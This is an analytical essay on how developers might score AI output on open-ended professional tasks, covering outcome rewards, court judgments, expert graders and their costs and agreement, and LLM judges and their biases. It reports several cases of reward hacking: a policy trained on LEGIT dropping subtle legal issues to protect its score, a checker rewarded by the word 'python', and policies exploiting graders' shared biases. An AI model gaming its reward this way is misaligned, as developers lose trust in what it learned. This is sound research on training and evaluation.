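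Few firms have an audience large enough to train a model this way, but Meta does. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings for advertisers' texts. They collected past advertisements that differed only in their text, with the same image and target audience, and noted which version got more clicks per view. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which scored AdLlama's attempts during training. In a ten-week randomised trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher than those with a model trained only by imitation (roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent).

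That is good evidence that real outcomes can improve a model's writing without an answer key, but the task is much narrower than running a campaign. The advertiser had already chosen the product, image and audience, and had written a first text. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a steady signal, so the model learned to attract attention, which may or may not lead to sales. They had to penalize length because the model tended to write overly long texts. They left brand-building advertisements out of their main measure because those don't aim for clicks, and they list creativity and tone among the things the model's training did not consider.

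During training, a reward model scored the policy's advertisements by predicting Facebook users' clicks from data on older advertisements. The users never graded the policy's advertisements themselves. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding results from these advertisements back into training, which would let the policy discover new styles that work.

### Waiting to grade the memo

A memo may be hard to check only for now. In a year, the grocer will know whether sales reached the forecast and whether local rivals cut their prices. On this view, strategy has an answer key, and a developer could wait for it and train on it.

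Training models on real outcomes already works for forecasting, even when those outcomes are late and noisy. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's predictions about coming events, waits until the outcomes are known, computes the rewards and updates the model on a daily cycle. The researchers report that three openly available models improved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) calls such outcomes "inherently noisy and delayed", yet the trained system forecast more accurately than leading reasoning models of the time and could make money on prediction markets.

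A developer could use the same method to score the predictions in a memo. If a draft includes a prediction that warehouse rents will rise by 5 per cent, the developer can later compare it with the actual change in rents. The model could raise its reward by making only safe predictions, but the developer can prevent this by requiring predictions on the same questions in every draft. A model that learns to forecast rents and competitors' prices should write better memos.

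But a memo also recommends something, and what happens next depends on whether the recommendation is followed. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes its training events as having outcomes that are "independent of the model". An election has the same result whatever a model predicts, so one result can grade all 16 predictions in a group. If 16 memos make different recommendations, the grocer will follow at most one. If it opens stores and loses money, nobody will know whether supplying a local chain would have gone better. The training step compares attempts at the same prompt, but at most one of these memos will have a result to grade it by.

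Even that one grade is a doubtful measure of the memo's quality. The new stores might fail because of a currency crisis, or because the manager ignored half the memo. A good plan with a 70 per cent chance of success still fails three times in ten. A developer who rewarded whatever succeeded would sometimes reinforce a reckless memo and punish a sensible one.

Averaging over many firms reduces the effect of luck, but not the bias that comes from which firms take advice. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, studied consulting in Belgium using tax records of transactions between businesses from 2002 to 2023. They found that both the most and the least profitable firms tend to hire consultants, so a client's later profits partly reflect the condition it was in when it hired them. The Irish Times' *Are consultants really an utter waste of time and money?* (2025) reports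 that the study links consulting with growth in labour productivity, and that an engagement typically lasts about a year and a half. This is useful evidence about consulting in general, but a client receives many pieces of advice in that time, and the records don't show which of them were good.

Random assignment would remove the bias. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2012) describes a trial in which 150 of 432 firms in Puebla, Mexico, were chosen by lot to receive subsidised consulting. A trial like this estimates the average effect of offering consulting. To compare two styles of memo, a developer would have to assign the memos at random and persuade firms to act on them. If the better style raised the chance of a successful expansion from 50 to 60 per cent, the developer would need 400 expansions for each style, by the formula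 used for the advertisements (16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1²).

Delay is a smaller problem than these. Waiting six months for scores at every training step would be impractical, but developers could avoid most of the wait by using old business decisions whose results they already know. They would have to make sure the model hadn't read about those results in pre-training. Even then, the records would show only what happened after the advice each firm took, so if a new memo recommended something else, there would be no result to score it against.

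### Court judgments as an answer key

Law offers a better prospect, because courts regularly publish decisions with the reasons for them. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 such judgments from Korean civil and administrative cases. The model under test receives the facts of a case and what the plaintiff is asking for, and has to predict the court's order and explain its reasoning.

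For each judgment, a language model extracts a tree of legal issues. In one example, a family claims on a life insurance policy. The top issue is whether the insurer must pay. That depends on whether the death was an accident under the policy, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on the factual question of whether the man died by choking or from an existing illness. Every branch includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

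For each issue in the tree, a grader then checks whether the answer raised it and whether the answer reached the court's conclusion on it. An answer earns 5 of the 10 points for the correct final order, up to 2 for covering the issues below it, and up to 3 for reaching the correct conclusions on those issues.

Lee and colleagues had two groups of licensed lawyers separately grade answers to 44 of the problems. Their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually ask for at least 0.67. So experts can agree about complex reasoning in prose if someone breaks the question into small enough pieces and provides the answer to each. Here judges had already worked out the answers, as people had for competition problems in mathematics.

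The agreement partly reflects which cases Lee and colleagues kept. They wanted orders that the law determines, so they left out cases likely to involve the judge's discretion. These were criminal cases, where Korean judges choose a sentence within a range, and any civil judgment that mentioned compensation for damages, shares of negligence or liability, or compensation for pain and suffering. Excluding them is sensible for a benchmark, but deciding how much an injury is worth is also legal work, and it resembles the grocer's memo much more closely than the remaining cases do.

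The task also begins after much of a lawyer's work is done. The model receives facts drawn from the full written judgment, so they are largely the ones that turned out to matter. A lawyer with a new client has to pick those out from everything the client says and all the files. The tree contains only issues that appear in the judgment, so a good argument that neither side thought of gets no credit. In the agreement study, the lawyers marked coverage and conclusions issue by issue and were not asked how good an answer was overall.

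The method would be hard to transfer to the lease. No court has ruled on it, and the grocer wants the summary partly to avoid going to court. Past disputes over similar leases could show which clauses cause trouble. A checklist based on those disputes would be valuable and would move some of the work from the table's last column to the middle one, but it couldn't determine which risks this tenant would accept in return for a lower rent.

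Lee and colleagues also used the LEGIT score as a reward to train a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with GRPO. The model predicted more orders correctly and reached the court's conclusion on more issues, but it raised fewer of the issues that the court had considered. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid subtle points that might lead it to the wrong answer further up the tree. The scoring makes this a reasonable strategy, because in a case with six issues below the final order, omitting one loses at most 0.83 points, while getting the final order wrong loses 5. By contrast, giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents improved both its coverage of the issues and its conclusions.

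The trained model is better for someone who only wants to know who will win. A lawyer preparing for trial might prefer the older model, which was wrong more often but overlooked less. The test can't show which model is better, because another language model graded the trained model's answers using the same division of points.

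## Human experts as scorers: time, cost and disagreement

Developers can hire people who write memos, contracts or campaigns for a living to score a model's work, then use the scores as rewards in training. Whether this is practical depends on how long the scoring takes, what it costs, and how often two experts agree.

### Blind comparison in GDPval

The best-documented example comes from testing finished models rather than training them. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours.

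For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. They received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, which they ranked, explaining their ranking in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Seven models attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with a human professional's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Evaluating one model this way therefore took about a working year of expert time.

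The graders did not know which work came from a model, but they could sometimes guess. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, but this is not the share of cases in which two experts gave the same verdict. They score a grade as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two grades H₁ and H₂ of the same work,

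agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement averaged 70.8 per cent over all pairs of grades, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. Two experts would score 71 per cent if they matched exactly on 60 per cent of the work, differed by a tie on 22 per cent and contradicted each other on 18 per cent. Experts choosing at random would average 50 per cent if they never declared a tie, and 56 per cent if they picked equally among all three verdicts.

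In GDPval, experts agreed 71 per cent of the time. They agreed most often about the weakest models, because those models' work was easier to tell from a professional's. In training, the scorer has to rank several attempts by the same policy. Those attempts probably resemble one another more than a model's memo resembles a person's, and they will be harder to separate as the policy gets better. Experts might therefore agree less often when ranking them than they did in GDPval.

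### The price of 100,000 grades

Ye and Benton's training runs needed on the order of 100,000 scores. If each score took an expert one hour, the scoring would take 100,000 hours, or 50 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $10 million.

The experts would also have to be available whenever the training run needed scores. Spread over 500 updates, 100,000 scores is 200 per update. With 200 experts working in parallel, grading would take an hour per update, so the run would take at least 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks. Shifts around the clock would cut that to three weeks but require about 840 people on 40-hour contracts. A test suite that takes ten seconds per score could produce all 100,000 in about 278 machine-hours, or under an hour and a half on 200 machines.

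These figures depend heavily on the task. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts graded models' answers to Chinese legal questions by marking short criteria as met or not met. The paper reports a cost of about $1.50 per question per expert, and the total of $221 is consistent with three experts each grading 50 questions. Even if $1.50 paid for grading only one answer, 100,000 grades would cost $150,000, or 1.5% of the $10 million.

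The price per answer may be even lower, because Chen and colleagues had the experts grade answers from six models. Questions in the benchmark have 19 criteria on average, so if each expert marked all six answers in full, $1.50 paid for about 114 judgements, or little more than a cent each. It is hard to see how a lawyer could read carefully at that rate.

Much of the expense came earlier, when lawyers and doctoral students who had passed the national qualifying exam wrote a reference answer and criteria for each question. Three experts worked on every question, at $44.10 to $73.50 per expert. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 a question. Training can spread that cost over many attempts. If a policy answers the same question 160 times, the preparation adds about $1.10 to the cost of each grade.

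AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards for good work, according to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). A former journalist in the article joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took several hours, and the client cancelled the project within days of her start.

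The assumed $100 an hour is close to experts' average pay but too low for some professions. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, advertises an average of more than $95 an hour. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on pay, puts Mercor's average at $111 and its advertised range for lawyers at $60 to $150. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports hourly pay from $45 for a video editor to $250 for a dermatologist.

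At the upper end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Al Bayan's Arabic article *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* mentions listings by Mercor's competitor Surge AI that offer management consultants and investment bankers $300 to $500 an hour. At those rates, 100,000 hours would cost $30 million to $50 million. The laboratories also pay the intermediary's margin. Dagens PS reports that Mercor takes in about $2 billion a year and pays out more than $4 million a day. If both figures describe the same period, Mercor's margin is about 37 per cent of what it pays out.

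Large laboratories can afford sums like these. At the average of about $105 an hour that Al Bayan gives, $4 million a day pays for about 38,000 hours, so Mercor's whole network would do 100,000 hours of work in less than three days. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that another supplier, Handshake, now earns almost $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million.

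But those hours are spread across many clients and fields, and much of the work is writing problems and criteria. Only a small part of the network could judge whether a regional grocer should expand abroad. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, although he benefits if his experts seem scarce.

At an hour each, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million scores would take experts 2,650 person-years and cost $530 million. A developer who restarts a run with a different setting must also buy new grades, because the policy will write new attempts. A test suite can grade the new attempts at almost no extra cost. Developers can reuse old human grades to train a reward model, but then the reward model, rather than the experts, scores the new work.

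A training run that needs 100,000 expert grades is affordable, and it may even be cheap if the experts are grading short answers with a checklist. The premise that experts cannot supply enough scores is therefore too strong as a claim about money. But when each piece of work takes an hour to read, a run requires hundreds of suitable people to be available at the same time, and their reading speed limits how fast the policy can learn.

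### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement rates flatter graders, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers mark 100 criteria as met or not met and agree on 80. If each marks 50 as met, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. If each instead marks 90 as met, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so the same 80 agreements give a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

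Patwardhan and colleagues do not report kappa for GDPval and consider such statistics less suitable for ordered grades such as loss, tie and win. But Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, call a weighted form of kappa standard for such grades. Under GDPval's definition of agreement, two graders who gave losses, ties and wins at the same rates as each other would agree at least 50 per cent of the time by chance, so the observed agreement of 70.8 per cent corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.42.

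Experts still disagree when they score with a precise checklist. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that sells training data, has 1,100 questions from law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Every criterion is supposed to test a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and be objective enough for most readers to agree on it. Two experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions, and their kappa was 0.589. If about half the criteria were met, they gave different marks on roughly one criterion in five.

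In a separate check, an independent expert reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9 per cent as valid. The figure is not corrected for chance, and approving a sensible criterion is easier than thinking of one. Still, it suggests that experts can agree on what an answer should contain but disagree on whether a given answer contains it. For example, a criterion for the grocer's memo might require it to explain how local rivals could respond. If the memo includes the line "competitors may cut prices", one consultant might accept this as an explanation while another would want to know which competitors and by how much.

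For *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked finance professionals and AI models to build spreadsheets for company valuations, mergers and similar work. The professionals took 18 hours on average, and grading took more than two and a half hours per task. The scoring guides have up to 140 criteria and describe what earns each number of points. In one guide, a spreadsheet earns 50 points if all its sources are permitted and clearly identified, but 20 if a single label is imprecise. Two or three graders marked each spreadsheet, and their scores had a correlation of 0.986 with each other and 0.965 with the lead expert's.

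If one grader always gives ten points less than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match, so a correlation of 0.986 does not mean that the graders agreed 98.6 per cent of the time. A constant difference like this would be harmless for GRPO. But correlation also depends on how much the work varies in quality, and here scores varied widely, from 35 to 89 per cent. Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and each grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between two graders is then 225 ÷ (225 + 4), or 0.98. If the same graders, with errors of the same size, mark a group of similar attempts whose quality has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation drops to 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5.

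A finance analyst also guided the graders in this study and verified their scorecards afterwards, so the final scores may be more alike than unaided ones would have been. Even so, the result is good evidence that detailed instructions can make experts consistent on work that takes days to produce. The remaining disagreements were mostly about whether someone else could check, maintain and rely on the spreadsheet, and rarely about numbers.

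Many researchers do not publish agreement figures. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long texts. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they settled disagreements.

### Why experts disagree

Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer and another fails it. Perhaps the first reviewer overlooked the omission, and someone can correct the grade. Perhaps the instructions asked only about eligibility, so the developer should add the deadline and recheck earlier grades. Or perhaps both reviewers noticed the omission, but one thinks a correct answer about eligibility is good enough. In that case neither has made a mistake,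 and whoever runs the scheme has to decide what the chatbot is for.

Graders may disagree because one of them overlooked something, because the instructions have a gap, or because they hold different standards. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish these causes, but they need different remedies. Adding graders helps with oversights, because different people overlook different things. It helps much less with a gap in the instructions, because each new grader also has to guess how to fill it. When standards differ, adding graders only shows how many people hold each view.

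Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined a disagreement of this sort in detail. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded the same 15 bar-exam answers, five for each of three questions. All had the official grading rules and the model answers, which they had written themselves along with the questions. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.36, compared with 0.87 for Lee and colleagues' lawyers. It was 0.75 on two of the questions, but −0.34 on the third, which is worse than chance.

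That question was about when a company is bound by its director's actions. The answer depended on an exception that protects outsiders who acted in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section that contains the exception. All three examiners accepted the conclusion and noticed the missing citation. For one of these answers, one examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 out of 10, while the other two considered it good and gave 7 and 8. The official rules allow 0 to 1 points for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when the decisive citation is missing.

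With only 15 answers, the overall alpha is very uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.71). But the individual scores show fairly clearly that the examiners disagreed about how much a missing citation matters, not that they were careless. The average of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, a middling score, though none of the examiners thought the answer was middling. A majority vote gives a 7 and teaches the policy that it can leave out the citation. If the Bar Council added one sentence to its rules, the examiners might well agree, but the Council would first have to decide which of them was right.

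The disagreement also creates a practical problem for training. The strict examiner's average over the 15 answers was 4.7, compared with 6.3 for each of the others, and most of the gap came from the three answers without the citation. If 16 different experts each grade one of 16 attempts at a memo, the draft graded by the strictest will look worse than it is. Giving the whole group to one expert avoids this, but at an hour per attempt each update then takes 16 hours instead of one, and 500 updates take 8,000 working hours, or four years. GDPval compares every attempt with the same piece of human work. This is a sensible compromise because a strict grader will be strict about both, though it does not help when graders care about different things.

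Even experts with long experience disagree. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which the organisers sent 166 papers to two independent committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A larger repeat in 2021 found the same level of disagreement. Two organisers of the first experiment estimated from its data that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective.

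### What more graders can fix

For random errors, it is possible to calculate how much extra grading would make up for the disagreement. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p = 0.82, so each expert is right about 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three experts is right about 92 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five about 96 per cent. These figures only illustrate how GDPval's 71 per cent might arise, because its measure gives half credit for ties and some of its comparisons may have no right answer.

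For training, the important quantity is how well the scores separate better work from worse. An expert who errs 18 per cent of the time in each direction has a J (one minus the two error rates) of about 0.65, so the signal is 65 per cent as strong as with perfect graders. To detect it through the same amount of noise, a developer needs roughly 1 ÷ 0.65², or 2.4, times as many comparisons. With two possible verdicts and errors equally likely in both directions, this multiplier depends only on the agreement rate:

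multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × agreement − 1)

| Agreement between two experts | Each expert is right | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect graders |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 times |
| 71% | 82% | 2.4 times |
| 65% | 77% | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 72% | 5 times |
| 55% | 66% | 10 times |

Ye and Benton's figure of 100,000 does not account for human error, because they used a model in place of a human expert. At 71 per cent agreement, the same amount of information would cost about $24 million instead of $10 million. The cost would rise further if the policy's attempts became harder to tell apart during training, reaching $100 million at 55 per cent agreement.

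The extra hours go further if each attempt is graded by one expert rather than several. To match 1,000 perfect grades, a developer needs about 2,400 single grades on 2,400 different attempts. If three experts vote on every attempt, about 1,430 attempts are enough, but they require about 4,300 grades. Generating more attempts costs very little, so it makes sense to have only one expert grade each. A benchmark that has to judge particular pieces of work fairly has more reason to use several graders for each, as GDPval does.

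Experiments on noisy rewards in mathematics suggest that policies can learn from graders as unreliable as these experts. Gupta and Joshi describe two models, one that learned well with 40 per cent of its rewards reversed (a J of 0.2) and another that collapsed at 30 per cent (a J of 0.4). The experts' J of 0.65 is well above both. The mathematics problems had right answers, and the errors didn't favour any style of solution, so the comparison is encouraging about experts' random errors but provides little evidence about the effect of their tastes.

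The calculation breaks down when graders make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ, and a single grader's errors have variance σ², then the variance of the error in the average of n grades is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

The second term shrinks as the developer hires more graders, but the first never does. Suppose a single grader's scores are typically off by 10 points on a 100-point scale:

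| Graders per memo | Typical error if mistakes are independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

In the last column, the first nine extra graders remove almost four points of error and the next ninety remove about half a point.

An agreement rate cannot show whether experts disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. If nobody in a profession made mistakes, but 82 per cent of members preferred bold recommendations and 18 per cent preferred cautious ones, two members chosen at random would agree about 71 per cent of the time when comparing a bold memo with a cautious one. Experts who all wanted the same thing but erred 18 per cent of the time would agree at the same rate. Asking the same people to grade the same memos again a few weeks later would help to distinguish the two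 cases, because experts who make mistakes would sometimes contradict themselves, while those with different preferences would repeat their verdicts.

Even that test would miss a bias that everyone shares. As Tallam points out, five reviewers with the same misunderstanding will agree with one another and still be wrong, so their grades are reliable but not valid.

Some ways of making experts faster could create such a bias. A developer might let a model draft each verdict and ask the expert to confirm it. Tallam describes a controlled study in which researchers gave crowdworkers subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their answers towards the model's. Some experts may also consult a model without permission. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software,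 partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing it. If many graders rely on the same model, their opinions become less independent, though the developer still pays for each one.

A policy can learn to exploit a bias that all its graders share, as one did with the arithmetic checker that rewarded the word "python". If readers with an hour per memo are impressed by a long list of market reports but never open them, the policy will learn to cite more reports, whether or not they support its advice. To correct the scores, the developer would need a person or tool that opens the reports, because more readers with the same habit would give the same scores.

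## Language models as judges

A language model can open every market report that a memo cites, and it reads the thousandth memo as carefully as the first. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, describes an experiment in which a model wrote tests for AI agents and the same model, prompted as a judge, reviewed them. The judge caught an error that a hurried human reader would probably have missed: a source was listed as chapter 6 of a statistics textbook, but the saved file held only a university's home page.

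Model judges are also cheap. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and for each grade a judge reads 20,000 tokens (the request, the reference files and the draft) and writes 2,000 tokens of analysis. At these prices, 100,000 grades would cost $9,000, compared with $10 million for experts who take an hour per grade at $100 an hour.

| Scorer | Cost per grade | Time per grade | Needed beforehand |
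|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $100 | An hour | Recruitment and instructions |
| Reward model | 6 cents or less | Seconds | Thousands of human comparisons |
| Prompted judge, verdict only | 6 cents | Seconds | A prompt |
| Judge that reasons first | 9 cents | Under a minute | A prompt |
| Judge with a reference answer | About 10 cents | Under a minute | An expert's answer to each question |

### How a model arrives at a score

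A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The usual formula for turning the gap between two scores into a probability is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose the reward model scores two slogans for the grocer's campaign at 1.3 and 0.5. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts a 69 per cent chance that a person prefers the first. If the person in the training data preferred the first, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person preferred the second, training pushes the scores closer together, more than twice as hard, because the prediction was further off.

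The gap between two scores reflects the share of people who prefer one answer, which can differ greatly from how much better that answer is. Suppose 95 per cent of readers prefer a memo without a spelling mistake to the same memo with one. The formula turns this into a gap of 2.9 points. If only 60 per cent prefer a sound plan to one that would bankrupt the grocer, because the flaw is hard to see, the gap is 0.4 points. A policy would therefore get about seven times as much extra reward for correcting the spelling as for choosing the sound plan. Asking experts instead of laypeople helps if more of them see the flaw. Li and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on the preferences of non-experts has the same limits as they do, and so can't reliably recognise expert writing.

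A prompted judge needs no training. The developer asks a general-purpose model to grade a memo from 1 to 5, or to choose the better of two. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a free software tool for this kind of grading, mentions that on a short scale models may give most answers the same grade, such as 3 out of 5, and may return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same grade.

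Su and colleagues avoid many of these ties by using the judge's uncertainty. Their judge answers 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the reward is the probability it assigned to 1 divided by the total probability it assigned to 1 and 0. If it gave 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75. In their GRPO experiments with a small judge, a policy trained with this reward reached 30.3 per cent accuracy on exam questions, compared with 25.0 per cent when the reward was either 1 or 0.

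A judge can also write out an analysis before it gives a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence on whether this helps as mixed, and they recommend testing it for each task.

A reference answer helps more, because the judge can compare two texts instead of working out what a good answer would be. This works best if the answer is short. Su and colleagues' judge was given only the last line of the policy's work and an expert's answer. For code, even comparison with a correct answer may not be enough. Li and colleagues normally selected programming tasks for training by running candidate solutions against tests. In one version of the experiment, a model judge compared the solutions with the correct answer instead. The policy trained on the resulting tasks solved 28.0 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 42.8 per cent when tests were used and 36.8 per cent before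 this training.

### Agreement with experts

The strongest argument for model judges is that they agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the same comparisons as the professionals in GDPval. It agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, while they agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time.

More comparisons can make up for this difference, and the judge is still much cheaper than an expert. Suppose again that every comparison has a right answer, that experts find it 82 per cent of the time, and that all errors are independent. A judge that agrees with such experts 66 per cent of the time is right about 75 per cent of the time. Its J is then 0.49, compared with 0.65 for an expert, so it needs about 1.7 times as many comparisons to give the same amount of information, but each one costs a thousandth as much.

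OpenAI is more cautious. It does not consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts, and it still recommends human comparison.

PRBench, which covers law and finance, also found that the best model judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another when marking criteria. Agreement is higher still on exam questions with short reference answers. Su and colleagues found a kappa above 0.87 between the verdicts of two large models on questions from many subjects. Both models also agreed strongly with human annotators on 500 randomly chosen answers.

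*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on longer answers. In a German law exam, candidates are given the facts of a case and write a full solution that names each relevant rule, explains its conditions and applies them to the facts. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received an expert's solution and graded ten aspects of each answer, from the correctness of the result to the choice of which problems to discuss in depth. Nagl and colleagues compared its grades with three blind human reviews of each of 45 solutions, and found a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60. That is respectable for essays, given that German examiners often differ by several points on the same answer, but it is well below the agreement on short answers. A long case has many good solutions besides the expert's, so the judge has more to decide.

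These comparisons all treat the judge as one more grader, which makes it look more reliable for training than it is. If 200 experts share the grading, one expert's preference for long memos and another's dislike of them partly cancel out, but a developer who uses the same judge for all 100,000 grades builds that judge's preferences into every grade. The 1.7 in the calculation above is based on random errors, so it does not account for a consistent preference.

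### Which biases matter

Model judges have several known biases, and some, such as leniency, are harmless in training. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations, and its overall scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. (The grades treated as correct were synthetic, although a second round of annotation checked half of them.) Like any constant difference between graders, leniency has no effect on GRPO if the judge is equally lenient with every attempt.

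Judges are also sensitive to the order of the two answers they compare. Developers can show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments but removes most of the order effect.

A preference for length is more dangerous, because the attempts in a group differ in length and the policy can easily write more. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70 per cent of the answers labelled too short, but only 14 per cent of those labelled too long. Li and colleagues first asked models to write sections of academic papers without a length limit. Some of the sections were two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores. Li and colleagues then set a target length for every section.

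Setting a target works for length because a program can count words. A judge's bias toward confident phrasing, or toward memos that mention every consideration, would be harder to control. The developer also has to discover the bias first, and a good agreement rate won't prompt them to look for it.

### Machine-written sections and expert originals

Li and colleagues found what looks like a serious bias in some of the strongest models of 2026. They took published computer science papers and removed either the abstract, the introduction, the discussion of related work or the conclusion from each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then judged whether the original or the replacement was better. They saw the two versions in both orders and were told to reason step by step before deciding.

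The judges chose the machine-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 write grading criteria for each paper. With those criteria, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

The criteria mostly listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so an introduction that summarized the whole paper met more of them than one that left the details for later. The human authors lost points for deliberately leaving things out. A judge with similar criteria would make the same mistake with the grocer's lease, preferring a summary that mentions forty clauses to one that explains the dozen that matter.

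If the originals really were better, training with these judges would push the policy away from good writing, because a judge that picks the worse of two texts between 63.5 and 84.6 per cent of the time has a J between −0.27 and −0.69. But Li and colleagues assumed that the originals were better and did not report asking human readers. They had Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's models, rate the writing in 400 papers and kept the 13 with the highest ratings. Many researchers write poor abstracts, and GPT-5.6 may have improved even some of these 13. It is plausible that the judges wrongly favour abstracts crammed with details, but the percentages don't show how often they picked the worse text.

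*on slop 1*, a LessWrong post, describes a small blind test in which the author preferred human-written text to a model's rewrites in 90 per cent of cases. The model judge preferred the human text in 5 per cent. The author's ranking reflects one person's taste, and someone who has read a lot of machine-written prose may recognise it even in a blind test. The author also warns that reversing the judge's verdicts wouldn't fix the problem. A judge can be wrong about polished prose and still be right that gibberish is worse than either text, so a policy trained on the reversed verdicts could learn to write gibberish.

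Li and colleagues addressed this by changing the judge's instructions. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the prompt that generates the grading criteria, to raise the scores of human-written sections relative to machine-written ones. They used eight papers for this and held out five others for checking. On those five, the human sections initially scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the machine-written ones on a ten-point scale. After five rounds of rewriting, they scored 2.8 points higher. The judging model was the same throughout, so it could evidently detect differences between the texts from the start, but the original instructions made it reward the wrong ones.

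The result is encouraging, but the method depends on correctly labelling which text is better. It rewards any criterion that separates human text from machine text, so it could also select for writing habits that have little to do with quality. Li and colleagues told the model to avoid "superficial tells", and the new criteria do include sensible requirements, such as leaving out details that belong in another section.

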